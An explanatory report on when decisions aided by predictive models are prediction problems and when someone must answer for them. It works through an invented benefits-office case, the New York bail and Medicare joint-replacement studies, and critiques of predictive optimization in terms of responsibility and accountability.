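# Accountability and Prediction in AI-Assisted Decisions: Which Decisions Someone Must Answer For, and How Responsibility Is Assigned

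## What separates a prediction from a decision someone must answer for

Banks, courts, hospitals and government agencies use statistical models to make estimates about people. A bank estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a court estimates whether a defendant will return for trial. Someone then acts on the estimate by refusing the loan or keeping the defendant in jail. Researchers ask how accurate such estimates are. Philosophers and lawyers also ask who must explain how the bank or court used them, and who must put things right afterwards.

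In this report, a decision is a prediction problem if its quality depends mainly on how accurately someone forecasts an unknown fact or outcome. It is an accountability problem, which is not an established term, if someone owes the affected people reasons, correction and redress, however accurate the forecast was. The same decision can be both. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) point out in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that people who build models use "prediction" more broadly than in everyday speech, for any fact the decision-maker doesn't know when acting, such as whether a patient already has a disease or whether it will rain tomorrow.

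### A benefits office buys a model

In an invented case, a city benefits office pays income support to households below an income limit. It buys a model from a software company. The company is the model's developer, and the office, which uses the model, is its deployer. For each claimant, the model estimates the probability that the household earns more than the limit, then recommends stopping or continuing the payments.

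One caseworker reviews the recommendations and can accept or override each one. The caseworker receives 100 a day, 50 to stop and 50 to continue. In an eight-hour day without a break, that leaves just under five minutes for each.

On one such day, five of the 100 recommendations are wrong, meaning they do not match the household's actual earnings. The caseworker overrides two recommendations, one of each kind. If both overrides correct errors, three wrong outcomes remain, and if both are mistakes, there are seven. One of the wrong recommendations the caseworker approves is to stop a benefit, and a claimant whose income is under the limit loses it.

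Five steps lie between her data and her empty bank account.

| Step | In the benefits office | What one can ask about it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The model gives a probability that she earns more than the limit | Is it accurate? |
| Threshold | Someone fixes how high the probability must be before the model recommends stopping | Is it justified? |
| Recommendation | The caseworker's screen shows "stop" | Does it fit the facts, and is it good advice? |
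| Approval | The caseworker accepts it | Did the caseworker have authority and good reasons? |
| Act | The office stops paying her | Is it justified? |

Only the forecast can be true or false. The claim "She earns more than the limit" is false. Her case does not disprove the claim "There is a 93 percent chance that she does", because a model that gives 100 people that score should be wrong about roughly seven of them. Testing that claim requires counting the model's errors across many cases. No such test exists for decisions. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a decision is accurate, since a decision has no "ground truth", the recorded facts against which developers check a model. People judge a decision by its purpose and how it affects people.

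### Who chose the threshold?

The threshold looks technical, and it is the easiest step to overlook. Scantamburlo and colleagues work one out for a bank. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, α the bank's profit if she does, β its loss if she defaults, and γ what the bank would earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending is worth pα − (1 − p)β on average and refusing is worth γ, so a bank that wants the most profit lends when

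p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose the bank makes 10 if the loan is repaid, loses 90 if it isn't, and would make 2 from the alternative. The bank then needs p, the chance of repayment, to be above 0.92. If it charges more interest and the profit rises to 20, the threshold falls to about 0.84. An applicant with an 88 percent chance of repaying would then get a loan that she would be refused at the lower rate, even though the forecast is the same, assuming the higher rate doesn't change her chance of repaying.

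The benefits office has to use the same kind of formula, with numbers that are less comfortable to choose. If it considers wrongly cutting off a household nine times as bad as wrongly paying one, it should stop payments only when the probability that the household is ineligible exceeds 90 percent. If it considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold falls to 50 percent. A claimant whose probability is 70 percent keeps her income under the first weighting and loses it under the second, and no amount of earnings data can settle which weighting is right.

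Philosophers of science debated in the 1950s whether prediction can be separated from decision. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that because evidence is never complete, a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) replies that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can report only their probabilities. The same probability that a vaccine is free of live polio virus might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and a scientist can't tell from the hypothesis which use someone has in mind.

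Rudner had already tried to answer this argument by arguing that whoever reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p. That has some force against a developer who presents its scores as pure fact, since somebody at the company decided that the testing was good enough to sell the product. But it doesn't refute Jeffrey's main point that the harm from a mistake depends on how the prediction is used. A benefits office could follow Jeffrey's approach by having the developer supply probabilities and choosing the threshold itself. The model in this case outputs "stop" or "continue", so it already contains a threshold. If the developer chose that threshold and the office never asked about it, the developer has decided how many wrongly cut-off households the city will accept.

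The later steps are even further from being true or false. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, described utterances that are neither true nor false because saying them is doing something, such as "I do" at a wedding. The caseworker's click on "approve" is the same kind of act, because it helps end the claimant's payments rather than describing their end.

When a file marks an honest claimant as a probable cheat and her payment is stopped, she needs the stopped payment reversed. Stopping it took a rule and an approval as well as a score. The forecast may well injure her by itself, too. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention philosophers who think people can wrong others merely by what they believe about them, but leave that dispute open. Lawyers have their own test for when a score already counts as a decision.

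### Accountability as a relation

If a step needs justifying, someone must justify it, and someone else must be able to ask for the justification. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, defines accountability as a relation in which one agent accounts to another for some state of affairs, by some standard. Bovens (2007), writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, says that an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

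In the claimant's case, the office might answer to an appeal tribunal for stopping her payments. The tribunal would judge that decision under the benefit rules, and if the office lost, it would have to restore her income. The developer would answer to the office for the model's performance. Their contract would set the standard, and the developer could lose the contract if the model fell short.

A model can meet one standard and fail another. Kroll (2020) notes in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that a credit score can be judged on whether it rates risk correctly, whether the lender could defend its use in litigation, and whether the resulting spread of risk across society is morally right. A model that gets 95 of 100 cases right may satisfy the contract even when the office has no defence at the tribunal.

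Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The city could publish the model's code and error rate, and still nobody would have to reply to the claimant.

In *Accountability*, Waldron (2014) distinguishes two senses of the word. Agent accountability is what an agent owes a principal, the person the agent works for. A house buyer can ask her estate agent for a full account at any time, without alleging that he broke a rule, and she decides for herself how to judge it. Forensic accountability means that a tribunal, or something like one, can assess a person's actions against an established norm. The caseworker and the office are agents of the city, so the council can demand an account from them. The claimant did not hire them, and as a voter she is only one of very many principals, which does little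 to help her pay this month's rent. She therefore has a better claim to forensic accountability.

An organisation can therefore do well in one sense and badly in the other. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which two political scientists found very accountable to the governments that authorise it and very unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The same would be true of a benefits office that sends the council careful monthly figures on errors and savings but gives claimants no way to appeal.

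Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences, even informal ones, separates being held to account from merely handing over information, but Waldron thinks an agent owes an account even when no sanction is in prospect. Bovens's version is more useful to the claimant, since an explanation that cannot lead to anything leaves her without income. But Waldron also requires the agent to give the account, as far as possible, in a form the principal can understand, which is easy to forget when the model is complicated. His requirement is about principals, so a claimant needs some rule that entitles her to an account she can understand too.

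On Bovens's definition, an AI model cannot be accountable for a decision because it has no obligation to justify it to anyone. IBM wrote in 1979 training material, quoted in Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025), that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Lechterman reports that Floridi and Sanders disagree, holding that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deletion is a consequence, but it does not give the model the obligation to justify that Bovens's definition requires.

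Greater accuracy does not remove the need for someone to answer for the decision either. Goetze (2023), in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, observes that even the most accurate system may make errors, and that technically correct outputs may still do harm. If the office's model made one mistake a day instead of five, the person affected by that mistake would have the same claim to reasons and repayment.

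### What "responsible" can mean

People use "responsible" for at least five different things, and arguments about AI often slide between them.

Causal responsibility means only that someone's conduct helped bring about the result. In an example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009), a visitor knocks over a valuable vase because a running child has shoved him into it. He helped cause the breakage but is not to blame for it. In the benefits office, the people who built the model, whoever set the threshold and the caseworker all have some causal responsibility.

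A role duty is what a job requires of someone before anything has gone wrong. The caseworker's duty is to check recommendations. Scantamburlo and colleagues say a model's builders have a duty to deliver a meaningful and robust prediction, along with the information the decision-maker needs to treat people fairly. Someone can neglect a role duty without hurting anybody. A caseworker who approves a recommendation without reading it has done the job equally badly whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

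A person is answerable for an action when others can justifiably demand that he explain it. Duff imagines a man who tells his neighbour that he has driven into her parked car. She should not blame him yet, but she can expect an explanation and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He may offer a justification, such as that he swerved to avoid a child, or an excuse, such as that the steering failed although he had maintained the car conscientiously. Either way he accepts that he must answer for the damage, whereas if he said that Jones did it, he would be denying this.

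Because the office stopped the payments, "the model recommended it" can be at most an excuse, though it often sounds like a denial. The excuse works only if it was reasonable for the office to rely on the model.

On one prominent view that Lechterman describes, people must be responsible in a deeper sense before others may call on them to answer. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) disagree in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, pointing to collective actions and to laws that don't require fault. Their view fits the case of the benefits office better. Otherwise the office could refuse to explain itself until the claimant had proved fault, which she can hardly do without the explanation.

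A person who must answer for a decision is blameworthy when the answer is not good enough. Duff's driver deserves blame if he swerved for a snail, or if the steering failed because he never had it checked. The caseworker deserves some blame if the claimant's payslip was open on the screen and plainly contradicted the score.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it need not involve fault. Duff uses the word more broadly, to include being open to moral blame. He cites an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled waters, which a person could commit without any way of knowing it. He thinks such convictions are unjust because they condemn people who did nothing blameworthy. Making the city pay the claimant what she missed is easier to defend because it need not condemn anyone.

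The law can also make answerability strict while making liability depend on fault. Duff explains that under a British drugs act of 1971, once the prosecution proves possession, the accused can escape conviction by proving that he neither knew nor had reason to suspect what he was carrying. A city could adopt a similar rule for benefits. Once a claimant showed that her income was under the limit, the office would have to explain why it stopped her payments, even if she had not proved that anyone was careless.

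### Control and knowledge

A person is usually to blame only if they could have affected what happened (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what they were doing (the knowledge condition). The shove takes away the visitor's control over the vase. If he had instead opened a door onto a vase that someone had just put behind it, he would have lacked the knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists freedom from coercion as a further condition, which can count as part of control.

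The caseworker had some control, because the override worked and the caseworker used it twice that day. But the manager, not the caseworker, controlled how long anyone could spend on the claimant's file, by setting the load at 100 cases.

Knowledge is harder to judge because philosophers dispute how much of it blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether a person must be aware that the conduct is wrong, or whether the capacity for such awareness could be enough. The caseworker did not know that the claimant was under the limit, so if blame requires awareness, the caseworker is not to blame. If the capacity is enough, the answer depends on what was in the file and whether five minutes was enough time to find it.

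The manager's position is different. Nobody in the building knew that this recommendation was wrong, but a manager who has read the model's test results knows that about five in every hundred recommendations will be, and that some of those errors will cut off people who are entitled to their money. Not knowing which claimants would be harmed is a weak excuse for someone who approved the arrangement knowing this. It is less certain whether anyone fully meets both conditions. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody does, and of many hands when the contributions are too scattered to sort out.

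## The case for treating many decisions as prediction problems

With a more accurate model, the benefits office would cut off fewer people who are entitled to their money. Some economists and computer scientists think many public decisions are like this. In their view, officials know what they want to achieve but misjudge a fact on which success depends, and a better forecast would help them more than anything else.

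### The umbrella and the rain dance

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dances cause rain. To decide whether to take an umbrella, a commuter who sees clouds only needs to know how likely rain is.

The difference can be written as a formula. Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the action, and π the payoff function, which is the rule for how good each combination of action and outcome is. The effect of the action on the payoff is

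dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the action with the outcome, Y, held fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the prediction term because calculating it requires a forecast of Y. An umbrella, for example, is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine. The other term, the causation term, is how much the action changes the outcome multiplied by how much the outcome matters. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so its causation term is zero. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its prediction term is zero and its value depends entirely on whether it brings rain.

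Suppose the commuter rates carrying the umbrella as 1 unit of annoyance and getting soaked as 10. The umbrella is worth 9 on a wet day and −1 on a dry one, or 10p − 1 on average if the probability of rain is p. She should take it whenever p is above 10 percent, so she only has to estimate p. A better forecast would improve her decisions, but a better theory of what causes rain would help only if it improved the forecast.

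This also changes which statistical methods are useful. Economists often use ordinary least squares, a method whose estimates are right on average. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine that it puts the effect of one factor at 1, give or take 0.001, and the effect of another at 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is mostly noise, so someone who only wants good forecasts would shrink it towards zero, even though that introduces a bias. Machine learning does this systematically by choosing the function f that minimises

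Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f).

The sum measures the errors on past cases, R(f) penalizes functions that would vary too much from one sample to the next, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Developers choose λ by holding back part of the data and checking which value gives the best predictions on that part.

The drawback, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, is that the weights inside such a model are a poor guide to cause and effect. That doesn't matter to the commuter, but it may matter a good deal to someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change.

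Treating a decision as a prediction problem relies on two assumptions. The first is that the action does not affect the outcome. Stopping a claimant's benefit can't change what she earned last month, but it can change whether she keeps her flat. If the office cares about that, it must also estimate the effect of stopping the benefit. The second assumption is that the decision-maker already knows the payoff function. This is easy to grant for the commuter, who bears both the burden of carrying an umbrella and the risk of getting wet. It is harder to grant for the benefits office, because the city saves the money while the claimant goes without it.

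### Who should get a new hip

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this idea to hip and knee replacements paid for by Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The operation costs about $15,000, and patients can take months to recover, so someone who dies soon afterwards goes through the pain without benefiting. Whether to operate therefore depends partly on how long the patient will live.

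They started with a sample of 7.4 million beneficiaries, of whom 98,090 had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. From insurance claims filed before the operation, they built 3,305 variables, such as age, other illnesses and earlier treatment. They fitted a model on 65,395 patients to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on the other 32,695. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, and including them would have brought back the causation term.

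They then simulated reallocating operations from the patients most likely to die to eligible patients who had not had one. Across all of Medicare, reallocating the riskiest 10 percent of operations would avert 10,512 futile ones a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

Those two figures total 49,045 people, and 38,533 is 79 percent of that. If patients were refused under this policy because they would soon die, about four in five of the refusals would be wrong. The death rate observed in this group, 24.2 percent, would put the share nearer three in four. This can happen even if the model makes no mistake, because most patients with a 24 percent chance of dying survive.

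A defender can answer that the number of operations stays the same. For every patient who waits, someone else gets a new joint, and more of the recipients live to use it. That is a good argument about how to share out a fixed number of operations, but it assumes that the people swapped in would gain as much as those swapped out. Susan Athey, an economist interviewed in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot* (Chipman, 2017), objects that predicting who will die doesn't settle the much harder question of who would benefit most. Kleinberg and colleagues had looked for signs of this problem. Patients at high risk of death did not differ significantly from others in their doctor's visits for joint pain, physical therapy or joint injections, which should all be related to how much surgery would help. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since none of those measures records how much better patients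 walked after surgery.

### Bail in New York

Bail is a cleaner case because the law had already fixed much of the payoff function. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, while guilt and punishment are decided separately. In the years studied, New York judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Jail prevents a defendant from running away, so the effect of detention is known and only the risk of failing to appear is uncertain.

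Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated a policy of jailing New York City defendants in order of predicted risk. The city could either reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 percent with the same jailing rate, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with the same rate of failures to appear, but it could not do both in full. The paper calls this outcome "crime", which is misleading because, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain in the working-paper version, the New York result measures only failure to appear.

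The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The model used their criminal records, current charges and ages, but not their race. It gave the riskiest 1 percent a 62.6 percent chance of failing to appear. Judges released almost half of that group, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The simulation assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption could be badly wrong if judges noticed something not in the file, such as a gang tattoo.

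Kleinberg and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they compared strict judges with lenient ones, since cases were assigned to judges almost at random. Relative to the most lenient fifth, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 percent of defendants and reduced crime by 18.7 percent. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an extra 6.3 percent. This comparison adds only defendants whom lenient judges had released, so it doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Second, they assumed the worst case for the model, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. More than half of the reduction in crime remained, as did 44 percent of the reduction in jailing.

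Another result casts doubt on the value of a judge's individual attention. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges using only the recorded facts, and jailing defendants based on its predictions led to less crime than the judges' own decisions. Judges sometimes departed from their usual practice, perhaps because of their mood or the defendant's appearance, and these departures seem to have made their decisions worse on average.

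But these results came from a simulation that assumed judges would follow every recommendation, and according to the working paper, only a real trial could show the actual effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) notes that people frequently override such recommendations. To allow for this, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) credits a New York tool with only a quarter of the simulated benefit, and still estimates 1,000 fewer jail stays a year and $34.5 million in savings.

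By then New York had deployed a new tool, which Ludwig's research centre had helped build. On the same recent data, the city's old tool recommended releasing 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants, while the new tool recommended releasing about 84 percent of both groups. The formal evaluation was unfinished, and these figures don't show how many defendants judges released because of the new tool.

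A simulation also cannot be used to decide which of its two main results the city should pursue. The city can take the whole benefit as fewer missed court dates, fewer people in jail, or some of each. Ludwig and colleagues describe this as a normative choice that policymakers still have to make. The working paper says the same about the level of risk that should trigger a warning to the judge.

Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to claim that better predictions of reoffending would lead to better sentences. Sentencing resembles bail in that a model can predict whether a convicted person will reoffend, but a judge passing sentence may also be weighing deterrence, retribution and remorse, which their data did not measure. They call the general problem "omitted payoff bias", meaning that a model can do better than a person on one outcome while doing worse on others the person was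 right to care about. They also tested for it in bail decisions. When they required the simulated policy to jail no more Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of the reduction in crime.

### Judging the judge by the opinion

A ruling on what a contract means is harder to treat as a prediction problem, because no later event shows whether the judge got it right. Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) argues that AI could still replace judges, and that we should assess it by what it produces rather than how it works. The argument is a thought experiment about programs that might one day write good legal opinions.

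His test is named after John Henry, the railroad worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. It doesn't have to beat someone as good as John Henry, because the railroad could never have hired a whole team of people like him.

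Volokh would judge legal rulings by asking a panel, perhaps of retired judges, which opinions persuade them. He chooses persuasion as the test because people disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, but each reader can say whether an opinion has convinced her that the result is right. For questions of fact, he would use cases in which the organisers already know the truth, and count how often each contestant finds it.

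If a program drafted opinions for judges and they almost never needed to change them, Volokh would promote it to judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. The firm stops reviewing every brief and relies on one overall assessment of the person's work. Volokh accepts that American courts would need constitutional changes first.

He answers readers who want a judge to have a conscience by arguing that an oath of office and a sense of personal responsibility are valuable as means to fair and sound results. People who want compassion can ask the panel which opinions are most compassionate. He argues that a litigant needs a compassionate judgment, and that it may not matter whether the judge feels anything.

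Sincerity is a harder problem, because a program's written reasons might not describe how it reached its result. Volokh concedes this, but replies that human judges often can't say with confidence why they believed a witness either, and that they also offer explanations they hope will persuade. He would still expect more written reasons from an AI judge than from a human one, since it would have no personal character for people to trust.

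Volokh would still require reasons for a decision, but would not require a person to answer for them. That would be a real improvement for a claimant who currently gets a one-line letter. But the quality of an opinion depends on the record. If her payslip never reached the file, a program could write a persuasive opinion against her, and so could a human judge. Promoting the program once it has passed the test, as Volokh proposes, would also end the routine check on each case. The argument for ending these checks is strong if they rarely catch errors, but much weaker if nobody has recorded how often they do.

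### Software is easier to correct

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues nearly the opposite of the IBM training material quoted earlier, which said that a computer can never be held accountable. A company can record everything its self-driving cars do, take them off the road and rewrite their software. Doing the same to human drivers would require constant surveillance and brain surgery. He suggests that people who use the IBM line mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. He agrees with that, but he sees punishment as a clumsy way to improve behaviour and thinks we should prefer one that works better.

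Masley's main example is a cat killed in San Francisco by a car from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. He guesses that human drivers hit 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many of those drivers leave before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo car has the company's name on it, so people know whom to complain to, and the company could lose money from bad publicity.

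The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the surgery and bail studies, makes a similar argument about race in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). He compares a study of employers' responses to nearly identical résumés with a study of software used in medical care, both of which found racial injustice. The résumé study found bias on average but did not show that any particular firm was at fault, and training people out of unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. For the medical software, he writes that his team and the manufacturer had each already built a prototype that would fix the bias.

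Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, explain why software is easier to investigate than a person. An employer accused of turning down a woman because of her sex may lie about the reason or not know it. If a model scored her application, an investigator can change one feature of the application, run the model again and see whether the score changes. The investigator has to run the model because reading its code is not enough to know what it will do. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to keep the training data and other components of their models. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

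The benefits office could use the same technique. It could enter the claimant's correct earnings, see whether the recommendation changes, and then search for other households with the same error. One correction might help thousands of people, but the error might already have harmed them by the time anyone looked.

Masley shows that the owner of a system can correct it, but not that the owner will. An insurer that saves money whenever its model wrongly rejects a claim can fix the model but has little reason to, and the people whose claims it rejects want it fixed but can't change the software. In the Waymo example, too, the pressure falls on the company. The car accounts to nobody in Bovens's terms, and Masley describes a company that outsiders can identify and push into changing its product. That outside pressure is valuable, and it makes the company the one that must answer.

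### Who has to answer on this view

Someone can still answer for a decision that is treated as a prediction problem. In their work on discrimination, Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors distinguish the program that scores people from the program that builds it out of data. People choose the outcome to predict, the facts the building program may use and the past cases it learns from. Kleinberg and colleagues say that human bias can enter through these choices, and that regulators should examine them closely. The result depends heavily on the outcome chosen, called the target variable. For instance, a company that wants good salespeople might train its model to predict revenue, and an investigator could then ask whether that was a reasonable choice.

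The payoff function and the threshold need the same scrutiny, since they turn a score into an action. In the three cases so far, the choices were these:

| Choice | Benefits office | New York bail | Joint replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff function | How bad it is to stop a valid benefit, compared with paying an invalid one | Missed court dates, weighed against time in jail | An operation is futile if the patient dies within the year |
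| Target variable | Earnings above the limit | Failure to appear in court | Death one to twelve months after surgery |
| Threshold | The probability at which the screen shows "stop" | The risk above which defendants go to jail | The riskiest 10 percent |

Whoever made these choices has to justify them. This is practical because the choices are few and can be written down in advance, and the people who make them usually have more power than a caseworker with five minutes for each file. A manager who leaves the software at its default threshold has also made a choice and has to answer for it.

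On this view, the claimant can challenge only the threshold, the target variable and the facts in her file. If all three are sound, her lost income is an expected loss under a justified rule, just as some patients would wait for a new hip although they had years to live. A defender of this view can still support appeals and back payment by counting uncorrected errors as losses in the payoff function and funding appeals when they reduce those losses by enough. Critics think the office owes her an appeal even when the reduction would be too small to justify funding one on these grounds.

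## The case that some decisions need a person who answers for them

Critics of systems like the benefits office's model make two claims that are easily confused. The first is that predictions about people often fall short of what developers promise. There is good evidence for this, though a better model might fix it. The second is that the office would owe the claimant something even if its model never made a mistake, so no improvement to the model could remove the obligation. What the office would owe her is a philosophical question, and the answers are more disputed.

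### Where predictions fall short

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future for use in a decision about that person. A college uses such a system if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. The definition excludes admitting everyone above a fixed test score, or using a model that imitates admissions officers' past decisions. The invented benefits office falls just outside the definition because a household's earnings last month are in the past, but several of the paper's objections still apply to it.

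Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight to study closely, based on how much the decision affects a person's life and how widely organisations use the system. One is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. Others score job applicants, borrowers and families whom a county might investigate for child maltreatment. Developers generally promise that their systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues describe seven flaws that undermine these promises, and report some evidence of all seven in each of the eight systems.

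The evidence is partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of tool and flaw, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance tool. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to developers publishing little about their products. This lack of information is a good reason to demand more from the developers, but it doesn't show that their products have the flaws.

A good forecast can lead to a poor decision, and this is the flaw that matters most for the umbrella argument. Wang and colleagues compare two students who may drop out of college, one because she plans to move to another city and the other because he is failing his courses. Suppose a model correctly puts her risk at 80 percent and his at 50 percent, and counselling would lower hers to 78 and his to 30. A college that counsels the riskiest students first would reduce her risk by 2 points when it could have reduced his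 by 20. The college needed to know how much counselling would change each student's risk, which is the causation term that was zero for the umbrella.

A decision can also change the outcome that the model predicted. In the earlier bank example, charging more interest raised the bank's profit on a repaid loan to 20 and made an applicant with an 88 percent chance of repaying acceptable. But higher payments are harder to keep up. If they lower her chance of repaying to 83 percent, lending to her earns 0.83 × 20 − 0.17 × 90 = 1.3 on average. That is less than the 2 the bank could make elsewhere, so it should refuse her after all. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a higher bail amount can likewise make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

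Past decisions can distort the data too. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. This was true, but only because doctors were more likely to put them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had treated these patients less because of their low scores, it would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

Wang and colleagues say they have found no problem in which someone could identify the best action without modelling cause and effect. A defender of Kleinberg and colleagues can reply that a decision can improve without being the best possible. Judges already jail some defendants to make sure they appear in court, and the bail simulation tested only whether they were jailing the right ones. That reply seems fair, but a city that buys a tool for ranking defendants may never consider alternatives to jail, such as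 helping them get to court.

Developers also have to choose something measurable to predict, and a model can predict it accurately while missing what matters. Optum, a health company, sells ImpactPro, a system that helps decide which patients enter a programme for people at high medical risk. Wang and colleagues explain that the system was meant to identify patients' health needs but predicted their healthcare costs. Costs are a poor stand-in for needs because some people have less access to care. A seriously ill patient who rarely sees a doctor costs little, so even a perfect forecast of her costs would give her a low score. COMPAS has a similar problem because arrest records don't include every crime. Where police patrol a neighbourhood more heavily, a model trained on arrests will overstate how often its residents reoffend.

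ImpactPro, the medical software, also gives the other side some support. Mullainathan said his team and the manufacturer could fix it, so at least one of these mismatches was fixable. But researchers had to find the problem first, and a patient with a low score could hardly have found it on her own.

The other flaws in forecasting are easier to state:

- **Unfamiliar populations.** In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it. Courts there jail too many people as a result.
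- **Limits to prediction.** COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, yet a simple formula using two facts did almost as well.
- **Differences between groups.** A score is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the people with a 30 percent score go on to reoffend. If one group reoffends more often than another, a calibrated but imperfect score can't also have the same false positive rate in both.
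- **Strategic behaviour.** A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age, which gave them a reason to take less care of their kidneys. That was one reason the proposal failed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and the organisations using their systems should have to show how they avoid these flaws, rather than critics having to prove harm each time. This seems reasonable because developers have most of the information. But a system can perform worse than advertised and still do better than a judge, and Wang and colleagues describe human judgement as inaccurate, costly and biased. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. Someone therefore has to compare the system with the alternatives.

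### Testing the policy as well as the forecast

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, propose a way to make that comparison. The four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* also contributed to this paper, though it is more open to the idea that predictive systems can help. The paper treats introducing a model as a change of policy. The model affects what staff decide, and their decisions affect what happens to people, so evaluators should measure these effects as well as the model's accuracy. They should also consider what else the organisation could have done with the money.

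An accuracy score doesn't show whether people will use a prediction tool or whether it will improve outcomes, and studies that have looked at these questions have had mixed results. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker.

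Sometimes the forecast is inaccurate. Epic, an American health technology company, sold hospitals a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues report that a 2021 study found an AUC of only 0.63. According to Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. Staff who receive that many alerts may start to ignore them. Another sepsis system seems to have reduced deaths, but the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, which are weaker than a randomised trial.

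These results are a reason to test each system where people will use it. They don't count against a system that passes.

### The price of an appeal

The remaining flaw on Wang and colleagues' list is that none of the eight systems seemed to offer a satisfactory way to challenge decisions. To challenge a decision, a person needs an explanation of it, access to the data about her, some details of the model, and someone who can review and correct the decision. Providing these takes staff time, which the system was supposed to save. Errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants could not correct the information about them.

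If ten claimants a day appeal to the benefits office and each appeal takes an hour, the appeals take ten hours, more than the caseworker's eight hours of reviews. The model may still be worthwhile. If staff needed half an hour per case without it, a day's 100 cases would take them 50 hours, and some claimants would appeal those decisions too. But an office that expected to replace 50 hours of work with eight may be reluctant to pay for another ten.

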